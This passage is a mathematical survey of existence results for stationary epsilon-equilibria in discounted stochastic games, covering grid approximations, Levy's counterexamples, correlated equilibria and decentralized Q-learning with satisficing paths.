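Jaśkiewicz and Nowak write α for the discount factor, so their bound is γ(1 − α + bα)/(1 − α). With α = 0.9 and b = 1 it equals 10γ, and for ε = 0.1 in normalised cost, γ must be below 0.005. With α = 0.99, γ must be below 0.0005. If costs lie between 0 and 1, we can relax this condition. Two probability densities have the same total mass, so subtracting 1/2 from all future costs does not change the difference between the expected future costs under them, and it halves the largest absolute future cost. With α = 0.9, any γ below 0.009 is then enough.

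Even a simple game can need infinitely many cells. Suppose the states are the numbers in (0, 1], and from state x the next state is uniform between 0 and x, whatever the players do. The total variation distance between the transitions from x and from a larger state t is 2(1 − x/t). For γ = 0.005, one cell can cover the states in (0.9975t, t]. It takes about 1,840 cells to cover the states from 1 down to 0.01, and infinitely many more to cover the rest.

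Nowak's original theorem also required ∫ sup r(x, y, a) μ(dy) to be finite for each x, with the supremum over all joint actions. The 2022 theorem covers some games that satisfy A2 but violate this condition. In one such game, a player chooses a number a between 0 and 1/2. The next state is uniform between a and a + a² with probability a, and uniform between 0 and 1 otherwise. The transitions vary continuously with a, even at a = 0, where the narrow interval has no weight. But by choosing a just below a point y, the player can raise the density at y to at least 1/y, and the integral of 1/y near 0 is infinite.

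Stationary ε-equilibria can also exist when costs are unbounded. Suppose stage costs in state x are at most a constant times ω(x), where ω is at least 1, and the expected value of ω at the next stage is at most k times its current value, with kβ < 1. Jaśkiewicz and Nowak divide costs by ω and reweight the transitions to obtain a game with bounded costs and discount factor kβ, provided A2 holds with the extra weight ω(y). If β = 0.9 and k = 1.05, the new discount factor is 0.945. A loss of ε in the transformed game is a loss of εω(x) in the original one, so the guarantee is weaker when play starts in a state where costs can be large.

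### Finite grids of states and actions

The partition into cells is an existence argument. It gives no method for choosing the cells, and the resulting game may have infinitely many states. Saldi and colleagues construct a finite game explicitly. In their basic case, states and actions form compact metric spaces, and stage costs are continuous in both. Transitions are setwise continuous, meaning that P(B | x, a) is continuous in (x, a) for every Borel set B of next states.

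1. Choose finitely many grid states so that every state is within a distance h of one of them, and do the same for each player's actions.
2. Assign each state to its nearest grid state. This divides the states into cells at most 2h across. Choose a probability distribution on each cell to serve as weights.
3. Set the stage cost at a grid state to the weighted average of the true cost over its cell. Set the probability of moving to another grid state to the weighted average of the true probability of moving to that cell.
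4. Take an exact stationary equilibrium of the finite game, which exists by Fink's theorem. In the original game, each player uses the action probabilities of the nearest grid state.

For example, if the states are the numbers from 0 to 1 and h = 0.01, the grid can be the 50 states 0.01, 0.03, …, 0.99, each standing for an interval of width 0.02.

To compare the two games, Saldi and colleagues fix the opponents' policies and apply each game's Bellman operator repeatedly to the same initial function. After t applications, each result differs from that game's lowest cost by at most a constant times β^t, and the constant does not depend on h. So they only need to show that, for each fixed t, the two results approach each other as h shrinks. They repeat the comparison for the cost of the equilibrium policies. This cost equals the lowest attainable cost in the finite game, so the difference between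 these costs in the original game, which is the player's loss, goes to zero as h shrinks.

If transitions are continuous in total variation, compactness makes the continuity uniform, so for any γ > 0 there is an h such that moving the state by up to 2h, or one player's action by up to h, changes stage costs and transitions by at most γ. Let E = γ(1 − β + bβ)/(1 − β), the bound from the nearby-game comparison. Averaging over cells changes normalised costs by at most E. A deviating player may use actions off the grid, and rounding these to the grid changes its cost by at most another E. The nearby-game comparison contributes E twice and the rounding contributes it once, so each player's loss is at most 3E from every starting state.

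For β = 0.9, b = 1 and ε = 0.1, γ ≤ 1/300 is enough. If states and actions are numbers from 0 to 1, and costs and transitions change by no more than the distance moved, a grid of 300 states and 300 actions per player satisfies this bound. With d-dimensional states, the same spacing in each direction gives 300^d grid states, and the distance between points in a cell also grows with d.

### How much continuity the grid needs

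Setwise continuity is weaker than continuity in total variation because it requires the probability of each set to converge, but not at a common rate across sets. Suppose state 2^(−n) leads to a uniform draw from the numbers between 0 and 1 whose nth binary digit is 1, and state 0 leads to a uniform draw from all numbers between 0 and 1. As n grows, the probability of moving from state 2^(−n) into any fixed set converges to the probability of moving into it from state 0. But for every n, the next state's nth digit is 1 with probability 1 from state 2^(−n) and with probability 1/2 from state 0, so continuity in total variation fails.

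This matters for the proof by Saldi and colleagues, whose induction over t uses a lemma about cost functions that converge at each state to one fixed function as the grid becomes finer. But the equilibrium policies change with the grid, and so do the costs against them. The induction shows only that the finite game's costs and the original game's costs approach each other, and both could keep oscillating, like the nth binary digit in the example. A small change of state could then change the expected future cost by a fixed amount, however fine the grid. Continuity in total variation rules this out because it limits the change in expected cost for all uniformly bounded cost functions at once. Under setwise continuity alone, the proof needs a further step.

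Their theorem also has a weaker conclusion than the one for countable cells. The required h may depend on the starting state, so the theorem gives a policy with small losses from one chosen starting state, or from finitely many, but not necessarily from all states at once.

Setwise continuity in states and actions implies a density assumption, although Saldi and colleagues present the absence of one as an advantage of their approach. Let (x_n, a_n) be a countable dense set of state-action pairs, and let μ be the sum of 2^(−n) P(· | x_n, a_n) over n = 1, 2, …. If μ(B) = 0, then P(B | x_n, a_n) = 0 for every n, and by continuity P(B | x, a) = 0 for every x and a. All transitions therefore have densities with respect to μ, which is the absolute continuity condition. When the action sets are finite, the continuity part of A2 holds automatically, so the theorem of Jaśkiewicz and Nowak covers every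 such game and gives a bound from every state, and the missing step matters only when a player has infinitely many actions.

The grid's main advantage is that it is explicit. Ward Whitt had already obtained epsilon-equilibria for games with uncountable state and action spaces in 1980. According to Saldi and colleagues, he assumed a uniform form of convergence in total variation and showed that suitable approximating games exist, but did not construct them.

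### State spaces without bounds

For state spaces that are not compact, such as the real line, Saldi and colleagues take compact sets K_1, K_2, … that grow to cover the state space, and merge all states outside K_n into one artificial state with averaged costs and transitions. They then apply the grid construction to this reduced game. Play that starts in K_n is the same in the original and reduced games until it leaves K_n. For any fixed start and number of stages, play is unlikely to leave K_n if n is large enough, and discounting limits the effect of later stages. It is natural for the approximation to depend on the starting state here, since a policy computed for K_n treats all states outside it alike.

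Tidball and Altman give explicit bounds for games with countably many states. Let I_0 be the set of possible starting states, and let I_n contain every state that play can reach from I_0 within n stages. If we keep only the states in I_n and set all payoffs after play leaves I_n to zero, no total payoff from a start in I_0 changes by more than 2Mβ^n/(1 − β), where M is the largest absolute stage payoff. They state the result for zero-sum games, but the calculation holds both players' policies fixed and doesn't depend on their interests being opposed, so it applies to each player's payoff separately in any game. If the players follow an exact equilibrium of the smaller game in the full one, no player can therefore gain more than 4Mβ^n/(1 − β) by deviating, from any start in I_0. With M = 1, β = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, n = 57 is enough. If the state is an integer that changes by at most one per stage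 and play starts at 0, this leaves 115 states.

### Games with exact stationary equilibria

A1 and A2 do not guarantee exact stationary equilibria, because John Levy and Andrew McLennan found a game that satisfies both but has none. Removing the density assumption would make the theorem false, because Levy found another game, without a density, that has no stationary epsilon-equilibrium for small ε. Several narrower classes of games do have exact stationary equilibria.

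For zero-sum games and teams with continuous costs and compact action sets, Saldi and colleagues require only weak continuity, which means that the expected next-stage value of any bounded continuous function varies continuously with the state and actions. A rule that moves the state deterministically and continuously satisfies this condition, although it is not setwise continuous. Weak continuity is enough in zero-sum games because the value is the only fixed point of a contraction that maps continuous functions to continuous functions. In other games, the players can switch between equilibria from one state to the next, so equilibrium costs may jump even when stage costs and transitions do not.

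ARAT games, whose additive costs and transitions rule out such jumps in the limit of policies, have exact stationary equilibria under A1 and A2.

Another class of games relies on noise in the state. *Stationary Markov Perfect Equilibria in Discounted Stochastic Games* calls its condition a "coarser transition kernel", and Jaśkiewicz and Nowak describe these games as having transitions without conditional atoms. Roughly, actions influence only some features of the next state, and given those features, the rest of the state still has a continuous distribution. Suppose the two drivers also observe a number u, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 at each stage. Both can go left when u is below 1/2 and right otherwise. This is an equilibrium in every state, and each driver's expected cost before u is known is 1.5. The noise replaces the shared coin and makes the sets of expected equilibrium costs convex.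 The noisy part of the state may also affect costs, as in the paper's applications to games with shocks and to competition between a few firms. The paper shows that the condition is minimal for proofs that work through the one-stage game.

Balbus, Reffett and Woźny (2014), in *A constructive study of Markov equilibria in stochastic games with strategic complementarities*, use order-based arguments instead of fixed-point theorems that need convexity. In their games, a higher action by one player benefits the others and makes higher actions more attractive to them. The current state and actions determine the chance that the game moves to a worst state, where every payoff is zero. Otherwise, the next state is drawn from one of finitely many distributions, which may depend on the current state but not on the actions. These distributions need not have densities, so the absolute continuity condition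 is not necessary for exact equilibrium either.

In an example from Balbus and colleagues, two partners each decide whether to work or shirk. Their returns from joint effort, s_1 and s_2, lie between 0 and 1. A partner who works alone gets their own return minus 0.8, a partner who shirks while the other works gets 0.2, and both get nothing if both shirk. More effort makes the partnership more likely to continue. If both returns are between 0.2 and 0.8, a single stage has an equilibrium in which both work and another in which both shirk. Balbus and colleagues start with future payoffs of zero, solve for the lowest equilibrium of the one-stage game in each state, use its payoffs as the next future payoffs, and repeat. The payoffs rise at every step and converge to those of the lowest stationary equilibrium. If they instead start from the highest possible payoffs and choose the highest one-stage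 equilibrium each time, the payoffs fall and converge to those of the highest stationary equilibrium. Both of these stationary equilibria are deterministic, and every other stationary equilibrium lies between them.

### Limits of epsilon-equilibria

In a finite game, stationary epsilon-equilibria have a subsequence that converges to an exact one as ε goes to zero. Levy and McLennan's game shows that this does not always hold under A1 and A2, and the drivers' example shows how it can fail. Suppose that at each stage a new state is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, whatever the drivers do, and the state does not affect their costs. For each n, let both drivers go left when the state's nth binary digit is 0 and right when it is 1. This is an exact equilibrium with a normalised cost of 1.5 each. As n grows, each driver's policy again converges to a fair coin toss in every state. If the drivers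 toss independently, each has a cost of 2.25, and the first could lower this to 2 by always going left, so the limit of these exact equilibria is not even a 0.2-equilibrium in normalised cost.

The two policies lose their coordination in the limit because each converges separately. If we take the limit of the joint distribution of actions instead, we get a single coin toss that sends both drivers left or both right, with a cost of 1.5 each. Jaśkiewicz and Nowak use this kind of limit under A1 and A2. They take stationary epsilon-equilibria with ε going to zero and find a subsequence whose joint action distributions converge. Each player's cost also converges, as does its cost from any fixed stationary deviation, so no such deviation is profitable in the limit.

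The result is a *weak correlated equilibrium*, which Hervé Moulin and Jean-Philippe Vial introduced for one-stage games. A shared random device chooses everybody's actions, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. Each player decides in advance whether to accept the device or play independently, and nobody gains by opting out. A driver who opts out here faces an opponent who goes each way half the time, and can get at most 2. Robert Aumann's better-known correlated equilibrium is a stronger requirement, because players learn their own recommended action before deciding whether to follow it.

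The theorem on weak correlated equilibria applies to a given starting distribution. It also covers games with caps, provided each player can always stay below its caps by a fixed margin. In an ARAT game, the shared device is unnecessary. If each player draws its action independently, with the same individual probabilities, costs do not change and the result is an exact stationary equilibrium.

### Assumptions and guarantees

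All the results below assume discounting or, in Takahashi's case, a positive chance of stopping at each stage. Costs are bounded and there are no caps, except where noted in the table.

| Result | States and actions | Main condition on costs and transitions | Stationary guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fink | Finite | None | Exact equilibrium from every state |
| Takahashi | Finite states, compact action sets | Continuous in actions | Exact equilibrium from every state |
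| Jaśkiewicz and Nowak, small losses | General states, compact action sets | A1 and A2 | Epsilon-equilibrium from every state, for any ε > 0 |
| Grid with the 3E bound | Compact | Costs continuous, transitions continuous in total variation, both in states and actions | Epsilon-equilibrium from every state, with an explicit finite game |
| Saldi and colleagues | Compact or locally compact states, compact action sets | Costs continuous, transitions setwise continuous | Epsilon-equilibrium from a chosen state; the proof needs a further step if action sets are infinite |
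| ARAT games | General states, compact action sets | A1, A2 and additivity | Exact equilibrium from every state |
| *Stationary Markov Perfect Equilibria in Discounted Stochastic Games* | General states | Coarser transition kernel | Exact equilibrium |
| Balbus and colleagues | States and actions in Euclidean space | Complementary actions and a worst state; no density needed | Exact deterministic equilibrium, by iteration |
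| Jaśkiewicz and Nowak, limits | General states, compact action sets | A1 and A2, plus a fixed margin below any caps | Weak correlated equilibrium for a given starting distribution |

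## A game with no stationary epsilon-equilibrium

Most theorems on stationary epsilon-equilibria assume that transitions have densities with respect to one fixed measure. For every discount factor β between 0 and 1, Levy constructs a game that violates this assumption and has no stationary epsilon-equilibrium when ε is small enough. The game has finitely many players, each with two actions. We follow Levy's convention that players maximise payoffs, so a player's loss is the highest payoff it could get minus the payoff it gets.

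### The game

The game has M players, numbered from 0 to M − 1, who take turns in a cycle. A state consists of the number of the player whose turn it is (the active player) and an infinite string of bits y_0, y_1, y_2, …, each +1 or −1. Everybody sees the whole string. The active player chooses L or R, and nobody else's action matters.

After each choice, play either continues or quits. If it continues, the turn passes to the next player and the string drops its first bit, so that y_1 becomes the new first bit. If it quits, all later payoffs are zero. Only the active player and the player before it in the cycle can receive anything at a given stage:

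| First bit | Action | Active player gets | Previous player gets | Then play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | L | 0 | 1/β | continues |
| +1 | R | 0.3 | 0 | quits |
| −1 | L | 0.7 | 1/β | quits |
| −1 | R | 0 | 0 | continues |

A payoff of 1/β one stage later is worth 1 now. If the next player will choose L with probability ℓ, continuing is worth ℓ to the active player, plus whatever it earns from its later turns. The active player compares ℓ from L with 0.3 from R when the first bit is +1, and 0.7 from L with ℓ from R when it is −1. So if the next player is nearly certain to choose a particular action, the active player wants to choose the same action when the bit is +1 and the other action when it is −1.

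The game has many players so that later turns don't affect this comparison. With M players, a player's next turn comes M stages later, and everything it can earn from then on is worth at most β^(M−1)/(1 − β) now. With β = 0.9 and 58 players, this bound is 0.0247, just below 1/40. With β = 0.99, getting the bound below 1/40 takes 827 players.

### Almost every state is nearly pure

Take β = 0.9 and M = 58, and suppose that some stationary joint policy is an epsilon-equilibrium with ε below 1/800. Every one-stage loss is then also at most ε. Let ℓ(z) be the probability that the active player chooses L in state z, and let z′ be the state that follows z if play continues. The payoffs give four cases:

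| First bit of z | Next player's ℓ(z′) | Better action in z |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | below 1/5 | R |
| +1 | above 2/5 | L |
| −1 | below 3/5 | L |
| −1 | above 4/5 | R |

In each case the better action has an advantage of more than 0.1 before we count later turns, and more than 0.05 after. The one-stage loss is this advantage times the probability of the worse action, so that probability is at most ε/0.05 = 20ε, which is below 1/40.

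Call a state nearly pure if the active player chooses one of the actions there with probability above 39/40. If z′ is nearly pure, the table shows that z is nearly pure too. The likely action in z is the same as in z′ if the first bit of z is +1, and the opposite if it is −1. (Levy's printed proof swaps the labels L and R at this step, but the result is correct.)

Any state w also has two possible predecessors, which differ only in whether the string starts with +1 or −1. The player almost certainly chooses L in the +1 predecessor if ℓ(w) is above 2/5, and in the −1 predecessor if ℓ(w) is below 3/5. At least one of these inequalities always holds, so play is nearly pure in at least one predecessor, even if it is not in w.

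Let u be the probability that a random state is not nearly pure, where every player is equally likely and each bit is a fair coin toss. The state's successor has the same distribution, because dropping a coin toss from an infinite sequence leaves another such sequence. If a state is not nearly pure, neither is its successor. Each such successor has two equally likely predecessors, at most one of which is not nearly pure. Hence u ≤ u/2, so u = 0.

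### Flipping one bit

Almost every state now has a likely action. Write g(z) = 1 if it is L and −1 if it is R. The matching rule says that g(z) = y_0 g(z′), and applying it k times gives

g(z) = y_0 y_1 … y_(k−1) g(z_k),

where z_k is the state k stages later. Suppose we flip a single bit of the string, at any position, and choose k beyond that position. The state z_k does not change, but the product changes sign. Flipping one bit therefore always flips the likely action, however far down the string the bit lies.

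No measurable rule can do this. Fix a player and let A be the set of strings at which it is likely to choose L. Flipping the first bit preserves probabilities and exchanges A with its complement, apart from a set of probability zero, so A has probability 1/2. Swapping two bits changes either none or two of the string's entries, so it leaves g unchanged, as does any rearrangement of finitely many bits. By the Hewitt-Savage zero-one law, an event determined by independent, identically distributed draws has probability 0 or 1 if no such rearrangement affects it. This contradicts the probability of 1/2, so the stationary epsilon-equilibrium cannot exist.

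A more elementary argument reaches the same contradiction. Any measurable rule agrees on at least 99% of strings with some rule that depends only on the first k bits, if k is large enough. Flipping the next bit changes g but not the k-bit rule, so it turns every agreement into a disagreement and vice versa. The two rules therefore agree on exactly half of all strings.

Without the measurability requirement, a stationary equilibrium does exist. To construct one, we put two states in the same group if play from them can reach a common state. We then pick one state from each group, let its player choose L, and use the matching rule to fill in the rest of the group. Strings that eventually repeat need separate treatment, but play from such a string visits only finitely many states, so Fink's theorem applies. The construction requires infinitely many arbitrary choices, and the proof above shows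 that the resulting policy is not measurable, however we make them.

### How small epsilon has to be

If every player tosses a fair coin in every state, continuing is worth about 0.5. L is worth 0.5 and R 0.3 if the first bit is +1, and L is worth 0.7 and R 0.5 if it is −1. Tossing the coin gives a player 0.1 less than playing L in both cases, and play almost never lasts until the same player's next turn. Tossing coins is therefore a stationary epsilon-equilibrium for ε = 0.11.

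Levy's bound of 1/800 can be improved. If "nearly pure" means a probability of at least 0.9, every comparison in the proof has a gap of at least 0.175, and the same steps rule out every ε up to 0.0175. The smallest ε for which this game has a stationary ε-equilibrium therefore lies between 0.0175 and 0.11. On the normalised scale, both bounds are ten times smaller.

Slight changes to the game do not restore existence. If changing the stage payoffs, transitions and β alters each total payoff by at most η, any ε-equilibrium of the new game is an (ε + 2η)-equilibrium of the old one. When ε and η are both 1/2500, ε + 2η is 0.0012, which is below 1/800. Levy measures changes to the transitions in total variation. Adding a shared random signal at each stage does not restore existence either, because only one player's choice matters at a time and that player does not yet know the next signal.

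### Policies that use the date

A Markov policy can do much better if we measure losses from the start of the game. Suppose every player chooses L from stage 53 on. At an earlier stage t, the active player chooses L if the first 53 − t bits of the current string contain an even number of −1s, and R otherwise. Every player before stage 53 then correctly matches or mismatches its successor. Later players can lose about 0.325 when their turn comes, but this is less than 1/800 when discounted to the start. The players can all stop counting bits at the same stage because a Markov policy, unlike a stationary one, can depend on the date.

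These policies are not subgame perfect, and Levy shows that no Markov policies in this game are. Let u_t be the probability that a state is not pure at stage t, meaning that the active player randomises there. The argument about predecessors now gives u_t ≤ u_(t+1)/2. Applying this inequality k times gives u_t ≤ 1/2^k for every k, so u_t = 0. Flipping bits then leads to the same contradiction as before. Levy adds that a similar argument excludes Markov policies whose loss is at most a small ε after every history.

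Exact Markov equilibria exist if we require optimal play only from the start. For example, the first player can choose whichever action quits, while the second player always chooses R. The first player gets 0.3 or 0.7 by quitting, and continuing would earn it nothing at the next stage. The second player's choice need not be optimal, because its turn comes only if the first player deviates.

This loophole closes if play continues with some small probability whatever the active player does. Play then reaches every stage with positive probability, so every Markov equilibrium is subgame perfect. Levy shows that the game has no Markov equilibrium if this probability is positive but small enough.

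### Equilibria with memory

One bit of memory is enough for the players to reach an exact equilibrium. The active player chooses L if the string has dropped an even number of −1s since the start, and R if it has dropped an odd number, so the first player chooses L. Each later player's prescribed action is the same as its predecessor's if the predecessor's first bit was +1, and the opposite if it was −1.

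Levy describes the equilibrium in terms of the previous player's action, which must mean the prescribed action. If players responded to the actual action, the next player would choose L whenever play continued. A player with a first bit of −1 would then always prefer R to L, because R would be worth 1 and L is worth 0.7.

Because the actions are prescribed, each player knows what the next one will do. Following the rule yields at least 0.3 more than deviating if we ignore later turns, and at least 0.27 more if we count them. This holds after every history, including those with deviations, so the equilibrium is subgame perfect. If nobody deviates, play continues until the first −1 reaches the front of the string, and the active player then quits.

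The dropped bits do not affect any future payoff, and neither the current state nor the date reveals them. A subgame-perfect equilibrium of this game requires players to treat two identical continuations differently, although the usual argument for stationary policies is that players have no reason to do so. If we added the parity of the dropped −1s to the state, the same policies would form an exact stationary equilibrium of the enlarged game.

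Equilibria with memory exist in a much wider class of games than this example. In *Equilibria for Discounted Stochastic Games*, first circulated in 1987, Mertens and Parthasarathy proved that discounted games with general state spaces have exact subgame-perfect equilibria. Their theorem assumes that action sets are compact and that payoffs and transitions vary continuously with the actions, in total variation for the transitions. These continuity conditions hold automatically when each player has finitely many actions, as in Levy's game. The transitions need not have densities with respect to a single measure.

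For finite action sets and bounded stage payoffs, the main idea is as follows.

1. For each state, start with the set of all payoff vectors within the bounds that discounting implies.
2. Let the players expect, in each possible next state, some payoff vector from that state's set. Find the equilibrium payoffs of the resulting one-stage game in the current state, for every measurable way of choosing these expectations.
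3. Replace each state's set with the equilibrium payoffs found in step 2, and repeat. The sets shrink, and every state keeps at least one payoff vector in the limit.
4. Pick any payoff vector in the limiting set as a promise to the players. By construction, an equilibrium of the current one-stage game delivers it, provided that the players receive suitable promises from the limiting sets at the next stage. Following these promises forever gives the equilibrium, because discounting makes the effect of distant promises vanish.

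Players' actions therefore depend only on the current state and the payoffs currently promised to them. In Levy's game, the previous player can expect 1/β at the current stage if the active player is due to choose L, and 0 if the active player is due to choose R, so the action can be inferred from the promise. The promise for a given state can depend on how play reached it, whereas a stationary policy would have to attach a single promise to each state.

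### The missing density

Levy's game is well behaved in most other respects. Its state space is compact, and its payoffs are continuous because they depend only on the string's first bit. Transitions are weakly continuous because two strings that agree on their first n bits still agree on n − 1 bits after each drops its first. But the game violates the absolute continuity condition, because the next state is a single point whenever play continues, and different strings lead to uncountably many different points.

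Randomizing only the later bits of the string would satisfy the condition. Suppose that whenever play continues, the next string keeps its first K bits and fair coin tosses replace the rest. Transitions then have densities. Only the first K + 1 bits of the current string can affect payoffs or later play, so the game is effectively finite and has an exact stationary equilibrium for every K, however large.

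In the equilibrium for K = 0, players choose L for certain when the first bit is +1 and with probability about 0.4 when it is −1. The next player then chooses L with an overall probability of about 0.7, which makes L the better choice at +1 and leaves the current player indifferent at −1. The exact probability at −1 differs slightly from 0.4 to offset the negligible effect of later turns.

This is consistent with the result on slight changes to the game. Redrawing the bits beyond the millionth barely moves the next state, as measured by the distance between strings, but it replaces a single point with a continuous distribution, which is the largest possible change in total variation.

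### Exact equilibria can fail even with densities

*On approximate and weak correlated equilibria in constrained discounted stochastic games* proves that stationary epsilon-equilibria exist for every positive ε when the absolute continuity condition holds and each player has finitely many actions. Exact stationary equilibria need not exist under these conditions.

Levy's 2013 paper tried to show this with a second example, but McLennan found an error in it. The proof relied on a list of all the equilibria of a small two-player game, but the list was incomplete. It omitted equilibria in which the second player chooses its first action and the first player mixes its first and third actions, both of which give the first player 1 − ε. These equilibria break the construction. Levy and McLennan (2015) explain in *Corrigendum to "Discounted Stochastic Games with No Stationary Nash Equilibrium"*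 that a topological obstruction rules out any repair along the same lines, and give a new example by Levy. The error does not affect the game with the string of bits.

The new game has eight players, and its states are the numbers from 0 to 1. From state t, play moves either to a state drawn uniformly between t and 1 or to state 1, where it ends with zero payoffs. These transitions satisfy the absolute continuity condition. Payoffs in state t are proportional to 1 − t.

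Two of the players, A and B, play a coordination game. A chooses up or down, and B chooses left, middle or right. Both get 1, except that they get 0 for up-right and down-left. Their choices also largely determine the payoffs of two others, C and D:

| Equilibrium of A and B's game | C gets about | D gets about |
|---|---|---|
| up, left | 1 | −1 |
| up, middle | −1 | −1 |
| down, middle | −1 | 1 |
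| down, right | 1 | 1 |

A and B also have mixed equilibria between neighbouring rows, but none of their equilibria gives both C and D a payoff near zero. Players E and F can make small changes to A and B's payoffs that leave any one of the four rows as the only equilibrium. C and D each play a version of matching pennies against an opponent of their own, and they vote more often for play to continue when they expect positive future payoffs. E and F's payoffs depend on these votes. Their best replies give C a current payoff of the opposite sign to its expected future payoff, and do the same for D. (If one of the two future payoffs is much smaller than the other, its sign may not be reversed, but this does not affect the argument.)

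Suppose there were an exact stationary equilibrium. Let W(t) be the point in the plane whose coordinates are C's and D's total payoffs, summed over all starting states from t to 1. As t increases, W changes by minus the current payoffs. The current payoffs point roughly opposite to W, so W keeps moving away from the origin. But W(1) is the origin, because no states remain to sum over, so no such equilibrium exists.

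E and F could avoid this contradiction only if they were indifferent, because they could then mix their actions so that the payoffs of C and D cancel. The game prevents this by tilting the lines of indifference by an amount that depends on t and varies as erratically as a Brownian path. W is differentiable at almost every t, so its direction can follow such a line only on a set of states of measure zero. The argument works for every positive discount factor, whereas the game with the string of bits has to be built for a particular one.

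A small positive ε removes the difficulty. If the states are divided into many short intervals, E and F can run through the four rows of the table in turn, one row per interval. C's and D's payoffs then nearly cancel, and W stays close to the origin. The most E and F can gain by choosing differently is proportional to the size of W, so it is less than ε when the intervals are short enough. As the intervals shrink, the policies of E and F converge, in the averaged sense, to independent coin tosses. A and B have no equilibrium against those coin tosses that brings both C's and D's payoffs close to zero, so the cancellation disappears in the limit.

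When Levy wrote in 2013, it was still unknown whether every game that satisfies the absolute continuity condition has an exact Markov equilibrium. Two published proofs that subgame-perfect ones always exist had turned out to be wrong.

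## Reaching an epsilon-equilibrium by revising policies

We can know that an epsilon-equilibrium exists without knowing how players would reach one. Suppose each player starts with an arbitrary policy, finds out how well it does, and revises it. In some games, players who make the obvious revision, switching to a best reply, never settle.

### Best replies that cycle

In repeated matching pennies, suppose both players always show heads. The second player, who wins only if the coins differ, loses at every stage, so it switches to tails. The first player now loses at every stage and switches to tails too. The second switches back to heads, then the first does too, and after four switches both are back where they began. Players who switch to best replies stay in this cycle even if randomised policies are allowed, because the only best reply is deterministic unless the opponent shows heads with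 probability exactly one half.

Other games have cycles that players can leave. Arslan and Yüksel define a *strict best-reply path* as a sequence of deterministic stationary joint policies in which one player at a time switches to a best reply, lowering its cost from at least one state. A game is *weakly acyclic* if such a path leads from every deterministic joint policy to a deterministic equilibrium. Teams and games with a potential function are weakly acyclic, because every switch lowers the common cost or the potential and there are finitely many joint policies. The shared network at β = 0.9 is also weakly acyclic. Always-light is the only best reply to every stationary policy of the other user, so each user switches at most once.

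If players in a weakly acyclic game revise one at a time, choosing at random among their strict best replies, they eventually reach an equilibrium, because some sequence of these revisions leads to one from any starting policies. But they need to agree on whose turn it is. If one driver keeps left, the other keeps right, and both revise at once, they both switch and still don't match. Gao, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Finite-Sample Analysis of Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Games*, credit Young with a remedy called *inertia*, in which a player whose policy is not a best reply still keeps it with some fixed probability. If each driver keeps their current side with probability 1/2, exactly one of them switches half the time, so they match after two rounds on average.

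Let L be large enough that, from any start, some strict best-reply path reaches an equilibrium within L steps. With inertia, the players follow such a path during the next L rounds with probability at least some p > 0, because one player can switch at each step while the others stay put. The probability that they have not reached an equilibrium after nL rounds is therefore at most (1 − p)^n, which goes to zero as n grows. Once they reach an equilibrium, no player switches again.

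### Learning the replies

To compute a best reply, a player has to know the transition probabilities and the others' policies. Arslan and Yüksel assume much less. Their players see only the states, their own actions and their own costs, and need not even know that other players exist. Such a player can estimate Q* by *Q-learning*. It keeps a table of estimates, and whenever it takes action b in state x, incurs a cost c and arrives in state x', it updates one entry:

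new Q(x, b) = (1 − α) Q(x, b) + α [ c + β min over b' of Q(x', b') ].

The step size α shrinks with the number of visits to the entry being updated. Each update is a noisy Bellman step. If the opponents' policies stay fixed and the player keeps trying every action in every state, the estimates converge to Q*. But if all players adjust their behaviour at every stage, the Q* each player is estimating keeps changing, and play can oscillate for ever.

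Arslan and Yüksel therefore separate learning from revising:

1. Time consists of long exploration phases. Throughout a phase, each player follows one deterministic policy, except that with a small probability ρ it tries a random action.
2. Each player runs Q-learning during the phase. Since the opponents' behaviour is stationary, the estimates approach the true Q*.
3. At the end of the phase, each player lists the policies whose action in every state has an estimated value within δ of the smallest. A player whose current policy is on the list keeps it. Otherwise it keeps its policy with a fixed probability, and switches to a random policy on the list if it does not.
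4. The next phase begins, with fresh estimates.

When δ is small enough and the estimates are accurate, the list contains exactly the deterministic best replies, so the players imitate the best-reply process with inertia. The random experiments distort the estimates slightly, so ρ must also be small.

The guarantee applies to weakly acyclic games in which players can get from any state to any other through some sequence of joint actions. For any probability p below one, if the phases are long enough, the players are at an equilibrium with probability at least p in every sufficiently late phase. If the phases also lengthen fast enough, the policies converge to an equilibrium with probability one.

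Arslan and Yüksel tested the scheme on a prisoner's dilemma whose state records whether both players cooperated at the previous stage, with a 30% chance of error. For patient enough players and a small enough chance of error, the game has two deterministic equilibria. In one, both players cooperate after a record of cooperation and defect otherwise, and in the other they always defect. The players revised their policies 1,000 times from each of the 16 deterministic joint policies:

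| Stages per phase | Share of phases spent at an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 25 | 53% |
| 50 | 78% |
| 100 | 93% |
| 1,000 | 99.4% |
| 10,000 | 99.8% |

Short phases fail because the players revise their policies using poor estimates. Reaching either equilibrium counts as a success in the table, and the theorem does not specify which one the players will reach.

In later work, Gao and colleagues give explicit bounds on how long the phases must be and how many the players need. Yongacoglu and colleagues, in *Unsynchronized Decentralized Q-Learning*, drop the assumption that all players revise their policies at the same time. Without that assumption, shrinking step sizes leave too much weight on data from before an opponent's last policy change. With a constant step size of 0.01, the weight on an old estimate falls below 1% after 500 updates. Inertia also makes it likely that all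 players keep their policies long enough for their estimates to catch up.

In general games, such schemes at most bring play into a minimal set of joint policies that best replies never leave, and play may cycle within that set. In matching pennies, the set consists of all four deterministic joint policies, so best replies still do not settle.

### Keeping a policy that is good enough

*Satisficing Paths and Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games*, by Yongacoglu and colleagues, studies a looser way of revising policies. A player is *satisfied* if its policy is an epsilon-best reply to the others' current policies. Under an *epsilon-satisficing* rule, a satisfied player keeps its policy, while an unsatisfied player may change its policy in any way, even for the worse. An *epsilon-satisficing path* is a sequence of stationary joint policies along which no satisfied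 player changes its policy. Such a path can stop at any epsilon-equilibrium, because every player there is satisfied.

Unsatisfied players can switch to any policy, which is enough to break the cycle in matching pennies. Suppose β = 0.9, ε = 0.5 and both players start by always showing heads. The first player is satisfied and the second, with a loss of 10, is not. Instead of switching to tails, the second player can show heads with probability 0.2. Its loss falls to 2, so it is still unsatisfied, and the first player is now unsatisfied too because it could gain 6 by showing tails. Both players can then switch directly to showing heads half the time, which is an equilibrium.

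### A path in every symmetric game

A game is symmetric if all players have the same actions and discount factor, and if permuting their actions permutes their costs in the same way and leaves the transition probabilities unchanged. The shared network is symmetric, but matching pennies is not, because one player wants the coins to match and the other wants them to differ.

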